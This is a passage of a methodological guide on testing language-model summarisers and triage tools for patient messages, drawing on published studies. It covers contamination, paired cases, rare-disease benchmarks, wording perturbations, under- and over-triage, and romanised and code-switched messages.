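- They can give the model the opening lines of a published report and ask it to continue. If it supplies the patient's exact blood results, it has seen the report. If it doesn't, it may still have seen it.
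- They can change the detail on which the diagnosis depends. A model that gives the same answer anyway is probably remembering.
- They can compare scores on public cases with scores on private ones.

Rewording published cases makes word-for-word recall harder, but a model can still recognise the patient. The RaDaR researchers used both reworded reports and private hospital records, but say they still can't rule out contamination.

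Developers who train their own model can also hold back whole diseases from training and then test the model on them. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model that scored 47.6% on diseases it had trained on and 7.0% on diseases it had not.

A summariser doesn't have to produce a diagnosis, so remembering one helps it less. But a message that resembles a well-known case report could prompt it to add details from that report that the message doesn't support. Newly written cases avoid this problem as long as they stay private. Keeping them private includes checking that the company running the model doesn't train on what testers send it.

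### Paired cases

A single case can't show why a tool got the answer right. Its summary may mark the 71-year-old "same day" because of her jaw pain, or because the tool marks everyone over 70 "same day". To tell which, testers write two accounts that differ only in the detail pointing to the rare disease, and check whether the summaries differ too.

Here is such a pair. The first patient may have giant cell arteritis:

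> im 71, new headach round my temples 2 wks now. jaw gets achey when im eating, have to stop and rest then its ok, prob just my teeth

The second sounds more like a tension headache in someone who clenches her jaw:

> im 71, new headach round my temples 2 wks now. jaw gets achey when im stressed, have to stop clenching then its ok, prob just my teeth

This version leaves out the sore scalp and the lost vision, because either would give the answer away even without the jaw symptom. The headache is now in both temples instead of only the right, which fits either condition. Everything else, including the spelling and the guess about her teeth, is the same.

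| Summary of the first message | Summary of the second message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw pain on chewing, eases with rest | Jaw ache when clenching | Pass |
| Jaw ache, possibly dental | Jaw ache, possibly dental | Fail: the deciding detail is missing |
| Jaw pain on chewing, eases with rest | Jaw pain on chewing, eases with rest | Fail: the tool has given the second patient a red flag she doesn't have |

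If the tool also suggests how urgent each message is, clinicians have to agree on the right labels beforehand. They might choose "same day" for the first message and "this week" for the second, because a new headache still matters at her age.

Testers should count a pair as correct only if the tool labels both messages correctly. Suppose they write 50 pairs, and the tool labels every message "same day". It gets 50 of the 100 messages right but none of the pairs. A tool that labels every message "this week" gets the same scores.

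A language model's output also varies from one run to the next, so two summaries may differ by chance. Testers can run each message 20 times. If chewing appears in 18 summaries of the first message and one of the second, the tool is responding to what the patient wrote. If it appears in 18 and 15, the tool is mostly including it regardless of the message. Testers can also show one summary of each message to a clinician who hasn't read the originals and ask which patient should come in first. This tests whether the difference between the summaries is clear enough to act on.

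A second pair could go back to her full message and change the five minutes of blindness to five minutes of grit in the same eye. Each pair tests only one detail, and the method misses any detail that nobody thought to test.

### What models have managed so far

Published studies mostly test diagnosis, so they bear on summarisers only indirectly. For *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model search for rare diseases in the notes of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of anonymised hospital records. Earlier researchers had identified rare diseases from diagnostic codes, but more than half of the diseases in Orphanet have no matching code. The model flagged 223 patients. Four medical students checked each mention, and 145 patients had a rare disease that at least three of the students accepted.

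The models under test then received a list of each patient's findings, about 128 on average, and named the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, included the right one for 40% of the 192 diagnoses and put it first for 20%. For the other four (Qwen 3 32B, Mistral 3.1 24B, OpenBioLLM 70B and Mixtral), the top-ten figure was between 23% and 38%. In most of the failures, the patient's findings included at least one typical of the right disease, though one among 128 is weak evidence. Some of the rare diseases may also have been old diagnoses unrelated to the hospital stay, in which case the findings would hardly point to them. All five are open models that were already dated in 2026, though the paper calls them state of the art. It tested no commercial models.

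Traditional rare-disease software is a useful standard for comparison. Exomiser, which many diagnostic laboratories use, compares a patient's findings, coded in a standard vocabulary, with a database of diseases. Reese and colleagues found that it put the right disease first in 35.5% of their 5,213 published cases, against 23.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the seven language models they tested. Several of the researchers belong to the group that develops Exomiser, and the models are old. But Exomiser did far worse when *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ordinary hospital records, using another program to extract the coded findings. It put the right disease first in about 5% of cases. Exomiser depends on somebody choosing the right codes, which patients don't use when they describe their symptoms.

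A test can also go wrong in its design. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* Accuracy was 16.5% for GPT-4o mini, 33.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 36.9% for GPT-5 mini and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are weak evidence of diagnostic ability because each model wrote its own version of the cases from a fan wiki. No two models took the same test, and a low score could reflect a badly written case as easily as a bad diagnosis. No doctor checked the cases. The wiki is public, so the models had probably seen this material in training.

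The automatic marking compared spelling and accepted words that were at least 80% alike. "Hyperthyroidism" and "hypothyroidism", which are opposite conditions, match at 90%, while two names for the same disease may not match. Reese and colleagues avoided both problems by first converting each answer to a standard disease identifier.

### Why case reports and hospital records give different results

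Models do better on tidy case reports than on hospital records in some studies, as one would expect, but not in all. Nguyen and colleagues describe a system called DeepRare that put the right disease first in 73% of cases from one curated collection but only 29% of cases from MIMIC hospital records. Yang and colleagues found the reverse, with GPT-5 scoring higher on hospital records than on RareBench. The table shows how often the right disease came first.

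| Cases | What the model received | Model | Right disease first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,213 published cases (Reese and colleagues) | List of findings | o1-preview | 23.6% |
| 1,197 RareBench cases (Yang and colleagues) | List of findings | GPT-5 | 35.3% |
| 192 diagnoses in 145 hospital patients (Eiz AlDin and colleagues) | List of findings | Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% |
| 4,306 hospital records (Yang and colleagues) | List of findings | RareSeek-R1 | 19.2% |
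| The same 4,306 records | Full text | RareSeek-R1 | 68.4% |
| 283 records from other hospitals (Yang and colleagues) | Full text | GPT-5 | 57.8% |

The form of the input seems to matter more than where the cases came from. Yang and colleagues tested their own model, RareSeek-R1, twice on the same patients, and its accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points when it received only a list of findings. The RaDaR researchers found the same pattern at three hospitals, where the share of cases with the right disease in the top five fell from 67% to 35%, from 73% to 29% and from 84% to 56%.

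This should worry anyone building a summariser, because a list of findings is a kind of summary, and the lists in these studies lost much of the information that identified the disease. But the comparison overstates how much a real intake would lose. Software made the lists and misread some of the text, so a good summary should lose less. The full records also held information that no patient would type into a form, such as scans, genetic results and responses to treatment.

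Accuracy also depends on the stage of the illness, because less is known early on. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from RaDaR's, gave models only what was known at a first visit, then added laboratory and imaging results. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 57.1% to 81.0%. An intake message is written before the first visit, so a score from complete records will overstate the tool's accuracy at intake.

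An easy selection of diseases also raises scores. In one collection that Nguyen and colleagues compared, 53% of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, and the best unaided models scored 20% to 24%. In another, only 2% of the diseases were that rare, and the score was 64.5%. The average over all 19 results was 43.3%, but the results vary too much for that average to predict how a tool will do in any particular setting.

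GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest leading general-purpose model tested in these rare-disease studies. Its successors may well do better, but the studies don't show by how much.

### A specialised model in doctors' hands

The RaDaR researchers also ran a randomised trial, which gives more evidence about use than a benchmark can. They recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, and 76 finished. Each physician diagnosed five real cases from their own specialty, first unaided and then with help. One group used the internet without any language models, while the other used the internet and RaDaR.

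| | Internet only (40 physicians) | Internet and RaDaR (36 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, unaided | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct, with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong diagnoses held with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

The gain of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32) is large and took no extra time. Physicians using RaDaR made fewer mistakes overall, but more of their diagnoses were confidently wrong, and they were unlikely to question these. Multiplying the last row by the share of wrong answers gives about 33 confidently wrong diagnoses per 100 cases with RaDaR, compared with about 20 without it.

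The trial doesn't show that a specialised model is better than a general one, because the comparison group couldn't use an ordinary chatbot. And since all 50 cases were rare diseases, a model that suggested a rare disease to every patient would not have been penalised for it.

### Seeing rare disease everywhere

A test can count false alarms only if it includes patients without a rare disease. The RareLens study included 114,689 such patients and 42,836 with a rare disease. Its screening model, which uses only first-visit information, caught 77.8% of the rare cases in a test set and correctly cleared 93.5% of the other patients. Of the patients it flagged, 82% had a rare disease.

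That last figure depends on rare diseases making up about 27% of the cases, a share no ordinary clinic would see. The table shows the results expected from the same model for 10,000 patients at three levels of rarity, assuming it performs equally well at each.

| Share with the condition | Patients with it | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (as in the test) | 2,700 | 2,101 | 475 | 82% |
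| 5% (all rare diseases together) | 500 | 389 | 618 | 39% |
| 0.1% (one dangerous cause of headache) | 10 | 8 | 649 | 1% |

In the bottom row, a nurse would have to follow up more than 80 alarms to find one patient. This might still be worthwhile for a disease that can blind someone within days if following up means a phone call, but it would not be if each alarm meant a hospital referral. Testers who add rare cases to a test set therefore have to reweight the results to the clinic's real mix of patients before they quote the number of alarms per patient found.

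Doctors also miss many rare cases. In a separate comparison with 23 physicians and 1,287 cases, the RareLens researchers found that unaided physicians flagged 36.9% of the rare cases. With the model's help, they flagged 56.9% and raised hardly any more false alarms.

A summariser can make the opposite error without naming a disease, by changing jaw ache from clenching into jaw pain on chewing. Testers will catch this only if they check ordinary messages as carefully as alarming ones. The ordinary messages also need to be written in the same style as the alarming ones. RareLens drew on hospital records and on published reports, which the researchers found by searching for rare diseases. If most of its rare cases come from reports and most of its ordinary ones from hospital records, a model could partly distinguish rare cases from ordinary ones by their style. Paired cases prevent this because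 both patients write in the same way.

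## Testing with unusual wording

In paired cases, testers change one deciding detail and check that the output changes with it. They also need to test changes in wording that keep the medical facts the same, and check that the output doesn't change. They call this kind of rewrite a perturbation. If the 71-year-old gets a same-day appointment when she writes in textbook English, she should also get one when she types the same facts on her phone with many typos.

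### How a perturbation test works

1. Testers choose a case with an agreed answer. For her message, the clinicians have agreed that the urgency is "same day" and that the summary must include the jaw pain on chewing and the lost vision.
2. They rewrite the message, changing one thing at a time so that they know what caused any failure.
3. Clinicians check that the rewrite means the same as the original. Some compare the two versions side by side. Others see only one version and decide how urgent it is, because people who have seen both tend to give the same answer twice.
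4. Testers run both versions through the tool several times with the same settings.
5. They compare the urgency labels and check whether each red flag is still in the summary.

The third step is the hardest. Here are seven rewrites of one sentence from her message, "Yesterday I couldn't see out of my right eye for about five minutes, but my sight came back."

| Change | Rewrite | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
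| Typing errors | yesteday i coudlnt see out my rihgt eye for 5 mins but its come back | Yes |
| Slang | my right eye conked out for 5 min yesterday, fine again now | Probably, but clinicians should confirm it |
| Hedging | I think maybe I couldn't see that well out of my right eye yesterday, for five minutes or so, but it came back | No: "that well" turns lost vision into blurred vision |
| Dramatic tone | Oh my god, yesterday I couldn't see out of my right eye for five whole minutes!! Thank God it came back | Yes |
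| Playing it down | It's probably nothing, but yesterday I couldn't see out of my right eye for about five minutes. It came back | Same facts, plus an opinion |
| Irrelevant detail | Yesterday, while I was waiting for the plumber, I couldn't see out of my right eye for about five minutes, but my sight came back | Yes |
| Missing words | yesterday couldnt see out right 5 min, come back | No: the eye is missing |

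Without the word "eye", she could mean that she couldn't see anything to her right with either eye, which would suggest a problem in the brain. A tool can't recover the missing word, so it should ask a follow-up question or note that the account is unclear. Testers should mark such cases separately from rewrites that keep every fact.

The amount of change should also be realistic. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain typing errors. A test in which every word is misspelled is a poor predictor of how a tool will handle ordinary patients.

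### Counting the changes

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a rewrite changes the tool's decision. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, use it alongside the change in accuracy:

> Flip rate = cases in which the decision changes ÷ all cases
>
> Paired change in accuracy = (cases that go from wrong to right − cases that go from right to wrong) ÷ all cases

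The flip rate is the share of cases for which f(x) ≠ f(x′), where f(x) is the tool's decision on message x and x′ is the rewritten message.

The share of answers that change can differ a good deal from the drop in accuracy. When Zhao and Yang added false health claims to questions, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano, each changed about 19.5% of their answers. Qwen lost less accuracy (6 percentage points, compared with 8 for GPT-4.1 Nano) because more of its changes were from one wrong answer to another.

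Some flips would have happened without any rewrite, since outputs vary between runs. Testers therefore run the original twice and subtract:

> Excess flip rate = flip rate between original and rewrite − flip rate between two runs of the original

Suppose testers have 100 original messages, and clinicians have agreed that 50 of the patients need to be seen the same day and 50 can wait. On the first run, the tool labels 90 correctly, misses four urgent patients and marks six non-urgent patients as urgent. The testers then run the originals again, followed by a version of each message with hedging added.

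| Change from the first run | Originals again | Hedged versions |
|---|---|---|
| "Same day" to "can wait" | 2 | 9 |
| "Can wait" to "same day" | 2 | 3 |
| All changes | 4 | 12 |

The flip rate is 12% and the excess flip rate is 8%. Suppose nine of the 12 changes replace a right answer with a wrong one and three do the reverse. The paired change in accuracy is then (3 − 9) ÷ 100, a fall of 6 points from 90% to 84%.

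That figure still understates the harm if most of the new errors affect urgent patients. Suppose seven of the nine do, and one of the three corrections is for an urgent patient the tool had missed. The tool now misses 10 of the 50 urgent patients instead of four, so its recall falls from 92% to 80%. The number of false alarms stays at six. Testers should therefore report changes towards less urgent care separately from changes towards more urgent care.

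Subtracting the disagreement rate between reruns can also hide a real effect. Suppose the tool gives a message the right label, "same day", in half its runs and "can wait" in the other half. Two runs of that message will disagree half the time. If hedged wording makes the tool choose "can wait" every time, a run of the original and a run of the rewrite will also disagree half the time. The excess flip rate is zero, although the patient's chance of getting the right label has fallen from 50% to 0%.

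For dangerous cases, it is safer to directly compare the share of runs that give each answer. If the 71-year-old's original message gets "same day" in 19 of 20 runs and the hedged version gets it in 11 of 20, hedging has lowered the share by 40 percentage points.

### Does wording change the advice?

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages in nine ways. They added typing errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks, hedging or colourful language, put the text in all capitals or all lower case, and swapped or removed the patient's gender. The messages were posts from a Reddit medical forum and questions from cancer patients whose records GPT-4 had invented. Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, answered the messages, and the researchers recorded whether the advice in each answer was to manage at home, to come in,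 or to have a test or referral.

On average, rewriting a case changed the advice about managing at home in 7.3% more cases than rerunning the original did. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described this as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but that range also includes changes from managing at home to seeking care. Changes from seeking care to managing at home increased by 4.6 percentage points. In cases where the researchers had clinicians' answers for comparison, wrong changes of this kind increased by 4.1 points.

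Colourful language had the largest effect. It raised the overall rate at which advice changed by 12.9 percentage points and the rate of wrong advice to stay at home by 5.9 points. Typing errors changed the advice about as often as the average rewrite did, but raised the rate of changes towards staying at home by only 1 point, which could be chance.

Overall accuracy did not change. A developer who compared only total scores before and after the rewrites would have concluded that wording made no difference.

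The researchers also gave the models diagnostic cases, without the two changes of tone. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount whether the model read a written case (7.5 points) or questioned a simulated patient (7.6). These figures suggest that the task mattered more than the conversational format, although the paper describes the problem as worse in conversation.

A small model, Llama-3-8B, wrote the hedged and colourful versions and also converted the tested models' free-text advice into yes-or-no answers, so some apparent changes in advice could be its mistakes. The tested models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may be different in current tools.

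### Comparing models with human readers

A change in a model's advice between two messages is more worrying if people would give the same advice for both. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 36 medical students and four models read 800 texts made from 200 original cases. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

The models almost never advised patients to manage at home, while the students gave that advice far more often, with a gap of about 37%. The researchers also concluded that changes in tone and gender affected the models more than the students. This second conclusion is hard to rely on because they used mutual information, which reflects how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the rewrite. A model that answers "no" to every message scores zero despite never changing its answer, because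 there is no variation to predict. Since the models gave nearly the same answer to everyone about managing at home, they would have scored low even if they were perfectly stable.

Another result matters more for intake summarisers. The researchers turned some written cases into conversations between a simulated doctor and patient, then had GPT-4 summarise what the patient said. The models' advice stayed much the same on average, but when the students read the summaries, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often than for the original cases, and tests and other resources about 20% less.

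The simulated doctor may not have asked about everything in the original case, or the summary may have made symptoms sound milder. Either would be a serious fault in an intake tool. The students often disagreed with one another, and experienced clinicians might have reacted differently, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, to check whether a summary conveys the right urgency, testers need to show it to the kind of clinician who will use it rather than rely on another language model.

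In a larger study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used doctors instead of students. They collected 7,356 sets of answers from ten physicians and compared them with those of five models. For each original case, they treated the majority answer of three physicians as correct. The full collection has 6,232 texts, including the rewrites.

GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the originals and the physicians scored 90.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 84% to 86%, so these results are less impressive than they sound. The comparison slightly favours the physicians, because each physician's answer helped decide the majority answer it was marked against.

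GPT-4o lost 10.1 points when the researchers made the tone more colourful. The rewrites were mild, adding words such as "really", "very" and "quite", at most two per sentence. The researchers changed the tone only in the forum posts and the cancer patients' questions, so the fairest comparison is within those two collections. The table gives accuracy before and after the rewrite, averaged over the three questions (manage at home, come in, have a test or referral).

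| | Forum posts | Cancer patients' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% to 83.1% | 89.9% to 85.0% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% to 79.8% | 90.8% to 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1% to 80.8% | 91.4% to 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.8% to 71.4% | 89.1% to 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.2% to 61.2% | 83.3% to 67.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 69.5% to 64.2% | 85.6% to 87.2% |

The physicians' accuracy also fell, by about 5 points. Part of that fall comes from the marking, because the physicians who read a rewrite had not contributed to the majority answer for the original. Even without correcting for this, GPT-4o lost about twice as much as the physicians, Qwen and DeepSeek lost even more, and Llama lost about as much as the physicians. MedGemma was fairly stable but started from a low score on the forum posts. The models differ too much to support a general claim that language models are more sensitive to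 tone than doctors, so a developer has to test the particular model used in the product.

### Too little care or too much?

*The Medium is the Message* (2025) warns that changes in wording lead models to tell patients to stay at home when they need care. It counted patients who lost a recommendation for care when the wording changed. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) warns that models recommend too much care, and even more after the wording changes. It compared the models' recommendations with what physicians thought necessary. The studies measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

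Rewording can lead the same model to recommend more unnecessary appointments and also miss more patients who need one. Suppose 60 of 100 patients need an appointment, and a cautious model sends 80 to the clinic, including all 60 who need to go. After the wording is changed, it tells four of those 60 to stay at home and sends six more patients who don't need to go. It now sends 82 patients, 26 of them unnecessarily, up from 20.

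The 2026 study includes real examples of both errors. In one, a patient had stomach pain with both diarrhoea and constipation after a spicy lunch. After a few words such as "might" and "possibly" were added, all five models recommended a test or other resource that none had recommended before. In the other, a cancer patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. In the rewrite, the patient reported "some difficulty swallowing" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect, and four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or tests. The physicians' majority answers stayed the same in both cases.

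Differences in method may explain some of the remaining gap. The two studies used different models and mixes of cases. The 2025 models wrote free-text advice that another model then classified, while the 2026 models answered yes or no. When the MedPerturb researchers asked some of the 2025 models yes-or-no questions, those models hardly ever recommended staying at home. Testers can't assume that unusual wording always shifts advice in the same direction.

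### When someone plays the symptoms down

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool for the public, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 30 scenarios in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added examination findings and test results. They presented these 60 cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to getting care, and whether a relative played the symptoms down. They marked each of the 960 responses on a four-level scale from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department".

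The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, the acid build-up that can follow missed insulin. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke. It also overestimated urgency, sending roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to DHInsights (2026). In one case of early respiratory failure, its explanation described the danger correctly but its advice was to wait. Testers who mark only the explanation or only the advice would miss the contradiction.

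Playing the symptoms down had a large effect. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift towards less urgent care, and no significant effect of race, gender or access to care. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 11.7 doesn't mean that the shift was 11.7 times as likely. If 5% of responses would have shifted anyway, this ratio raises the share to about 38%, and if 20% would have, to about 75%.

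A relative's remark, unlike a typing error, adds information to the message. The 71-year-old's daughter might write, "Mum gets like this when she's tired." A doctor could reasonably note this, but tiredness doesn't explain five minutes without sight in one eye, so the urgency should stay the same. The summary should attribute the remark to the daughter and keep it separate from the symptoms. Testers can check the effect of the patient's own guess about her teeth in the same way, by running her message with and without it.

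The headline figure has drawn a direct challenge. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the emergency rate rests on only four of the 60 cases. Under 16 conditions these give 64 responses, so the 51.6% in the original corresponds to 33 of them. The researchers ran the original cases through six leading models in several formats and obtained these results for the same four emergencies:

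| Format | Rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 17% |
| Message in natural language, answer limited to a letter | 21% |
| Message in natural language, free-text answer | 50% |

Natural wording made little difference when the model could still answer only with a letter, but allowing free text more than doubled the rate. In every free-text answer counted as too low, the model had recommended same-day care, which the markers scored one level below an emergency. In 60% of the free-text answers, whether to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was asked to check or report, a step that a single-message test never reaches.

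This is a good reason to doubt that 52% describes how often people with emergencies would get unsafe advice. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the test covered six models rather than that product. Same-day care also isn't always soon enough. Someone with ketoacidosis who reads "see a doctor today" in the morning might wait until the afternoon. The effect of a remark that plays down symptoms has to be judged separately from the overall error rate, because it is measured by comparing responses to cases with and without the remark.

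Testers should use the product's own answer format. If the clinic's tool chooses one of four urgency labels, they should test it with those labels. If it writes advice, they need clinicians to agree before testing how to grade answers such as "go today, or go now if your vision changes again".

### Everyday words, missing words and digressions

Replacing medical terms with everyday ones seems to cause less trouble than changing the tone. Zhao and Yang made this change to 100 questions from each of three collections, and the average accuracy of four small models fell by 1.4 points. GPT-4.1 Nano's accuracy did not fall. False claims lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, even when the researchers labelled them as unsupported.

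But understanding a patient is much harder than handling terms swapped one at a time. A vocabulary list might replace "jaw claudication" with "jaw pain", which leaves out the connection with chewing. The 71-year-old writes that her jaw gets "achey" and she has to stop eating and rest, without using any word that a list would match. Also, when a question came with a passage of evidence, the researchers rewrote only the question, so the model could still read the original medical terms in the passage.

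Joshi tested how three models handled typing errors, sound-alike words and missing words. The tests produced 270 scores on measures such as accuracy and recall, and 151 of them improved or fell by less than 5%. Missing words reduced performance the most, followed by sound-alike words and typing errors.

This is reassuring about spelling, but the tasks were judging the mood of tweets, classifying medical abstracts and answering questions about medical notes. A model can classify an abstract correctly with many words missing because the rest still reveal the subject, but a patient's message may state the decisive fact only once. If "right eye" is missing from the 71-year-old's message, nothing else in the message says which eye is affected. The most heavily altered versions also had up to half their words removed, more than most patients would leave out.

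Digressions are another problem, because people often tell a doctor about symptoms in the middle of a longer story. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write clean, moderately rambling and very rambling versions of 3,600 invented patients' accounts. BERT, ClinicalBERT and Flan-T5, three small models trained on the clean text, scored 97% to 98% on it and 79% to 87% on the most rambling versions. These models are far weaker than those in current intake tools, so their scores are a poor guide to how a modern summariser will do.

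### Has the meaning changed?

The rambling accounts also illustrate the main objection to perturbation tests, which is that rewording can change the medical information. In one example, a patient with psoriasis has sensitive skin and dents in the nails. The longest version adds hives, itching, a high pollen count and a new cat. A doctor could reasonably consider an allergy. If a model does the same, it has responded to the new information and hasn't necessarily been misled by the style.

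Changing the tone of a message can also change the case, though more subtly. Someone who writes "I think I may have lost my sight for a moment" gives weaker evidence than someone who writes "I lost my sight". Words such as "really" and "very" can make a pain sound more severe, and "some difficulty swallowing" might be milder than "difficulty swallowing". In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the physicians' own accuracy fell after the tone changed, as one would expect if some of the rewrites had changed the case.

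To address this, the researchers repeated their analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for the original and the rewrite. This removed about 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the type of rewrite. They then compared each model's accuracy on the original and rewritten versions of the remaining cases.

| | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 points |
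| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 |

These averages combine two changes of tone with two changes of gender, so they can't be compared with GPT-4o's 10.1-point loss under colourful tone alone. Some individual effects were still large. GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient should come in fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient sounded uncertain, even though the physicians' majority answer hadn't changed.

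This is good evidence that changes in medical meaning don't explain all of the models' losses. It is much weaker evidence that physicians are more stable than models. The researchers kept only cases in which the physicians' majority answer had not changed, so the physicians' score was bound to stay nearly the same. A fairer comparison would have a second group of physicians read the original text. Their disagreements with the first group would show how much physicians' answers vary without any rewrite, just as a second run on the same text does for a model.

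The method also misses some changes in meaning. The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that two messages are medically equivalent. Their question about coming in covers a clinic, urgent care and an emergency department, so a rewrite that made an emergency sound like a reason for a routine appointment would still get a "yes". The majority vote of three physicians also stays the same when a unanimous vote becomes two to one. The researchers call the remaining loss a conservative lower bound on the models' sensitivity to style, but this is too strong if some of the remaining rewrites changed the case.

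Testers can reduce the problem by asking clinicians for more than a single yes-or-no answer. For each version of the 71-year-old's message, clinicians could list the red flags, say how certain each one is, and choose between an emergency department, a same-day appointment and a later one. A rewrite would pass only if none of these answers changed. If the clinicians disagree, testers should drop the rewrite or give it its own agreed answer.

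Testers should also include wording that no language model produced. For example, they can explain the facts of a case to volunteers of different ages and backgrounds, then ask each to describe the case in their own words, as if writing to a clinic. Clinicians can check the accounts for missing or added facts before testers use them. This costs more than automatic rewriting, and volunteers who aren't ill may still write differently from patients. English rewrites can't cover the indirect expressions and spelling habits of other languages. All versions of the 71-year-old's message describe one patient's case, so testers can't count each as independent evidence.

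## Testing with written messages in other and mixed languages

Developers can test a tool in other languages by translating their English test cases and comparing the scores. This is a reasonable start, but patients' messages rarely read like translated documents. Some patients use Latin letters for a language normally written in another script, some switch languages mid-sentence, and some use expressions that are misleading when translated word for word.

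### Four kinds of message

The 71-year-old's most urgent symptom is the five minutes without sight in her right eye. A Hindi speaker might report it in any of these ways:

| Kind of message | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Another language in its own script | कल दाईं आँख से पाँच मिनट तक कुछ दिखाई नहीं दिया | The tool has to know Hindi |
| Romanised text | kal dayi aankh se 5 min tak kuch dikhai nahi diya | Hindi has no single accepted spelling in Latin letters |
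| Code-switching | kal right eye se 5 min kuch dikha nahi, now its fine | The tool has to combine facts from two languages |
| Indirect expression | kal aankhon ke aage andhera chha gaya | Literally "darkness came before my eyes", which could mean fainting or losing sight |

Romanised text uses Latin letters for a language normally written in another script. Code-switching means mixing two or more languages within one conversation, message or sentence. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, note that some linguists use "code-switching" only for changes between sentences and "code-mixing" for changes within a sentence, but many writers treat the terms as equivalent.

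Each kind of message needs its own stratum because a tool can handle one kind and fail on another. It may read Hindi script well but misread "aankh", "ankh" and "aakh", three spellings of the Hindi word for "eye". It may also translate every word of a message correctly and still report the wrong symptom.

Real messages often fall into more than one category. Testers can tag each message with every category that applies. They can also add messages that fit only one category, to help them tell which category caused a failure.

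Spanish already uses Latin letters, so the Spanish messages don't need a romanised stratum, but they should include cases without accents, because many people leave accents out on a phone. Without its accent, "tomó aspirina" ("he or she took aspirin") becomes "tomo aspirina" ("I take aspirin").

### The same languages in two scripts

Romanised messages are the norm for some services. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers sent to an Indian maternal-health charity. They drew 3,153 messages from about 133,000 conversations. Of these, 321 were in English, 1,058 were in the usual script of one of six other languages, and 1,774 were romanised. About 82% of the Hindi messages were romanised, but only 39% of the Marathi ones, so testers need to count how many of the messages their own clinic receives are romanised.

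Eight models sorted the messages into "emergency", "non-emergency" and "insufficient information". Their instructions included a list of emergency symptoms. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a tool's alarms that are right:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of 100 messages are emergencies. A tool marks 16 messages as emergencies and is right about 12 of them. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 for emergencies is 67%. Its F1 for the 80 non-emergencies is 93%. Weighted F1 averages the two scores according to how many messages are in each group, which gives 87%. This score can look respectable even though the tool missed 8 of the 20 emergencies.

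All eight models had their lowest weighted F1 on romanised messages. Each of the five strongest lost an average of between 1 and 8 points compared with the usual script. The largest loss in a single language was 24 points, in Nepali. The table gives two models' results in per cent, first for the usual script and then for Latin letters.

| | GPT-4o: weighted F1 | GPT-4o: emergency recall | Qwen3-80B: weighted F1 | Qwen3-80B: emergency recall |
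|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 to 79.9 | 75.4 to 70.1 | 82.0 to 77.8 | 78.5 to 64.9 |
| Kannada | 77.8 to 75.0 | 50.0 to 61.2 | 81.8 to 59.5 | 66.2 to 62.7 |
| Marathi | 68.6 to 64.9 | 38.6 to 52.4 | 67.4 to 55.9 | 44.0 to 54.8 |
| Nepali | 80.7 to 71.8 | 74.5 to 65.9 | 80.1 to 68.3 | 73.6 to 70.7 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 to 78.3 | 80.0 to 67.2 | 85.0 to 73.5 | 81.1 to 67.2 |
| Telugu | 81.5 to 73.1 | 64.9 to 58.3 | 77.6 to 66.6 | 64.7 to 63.0 |

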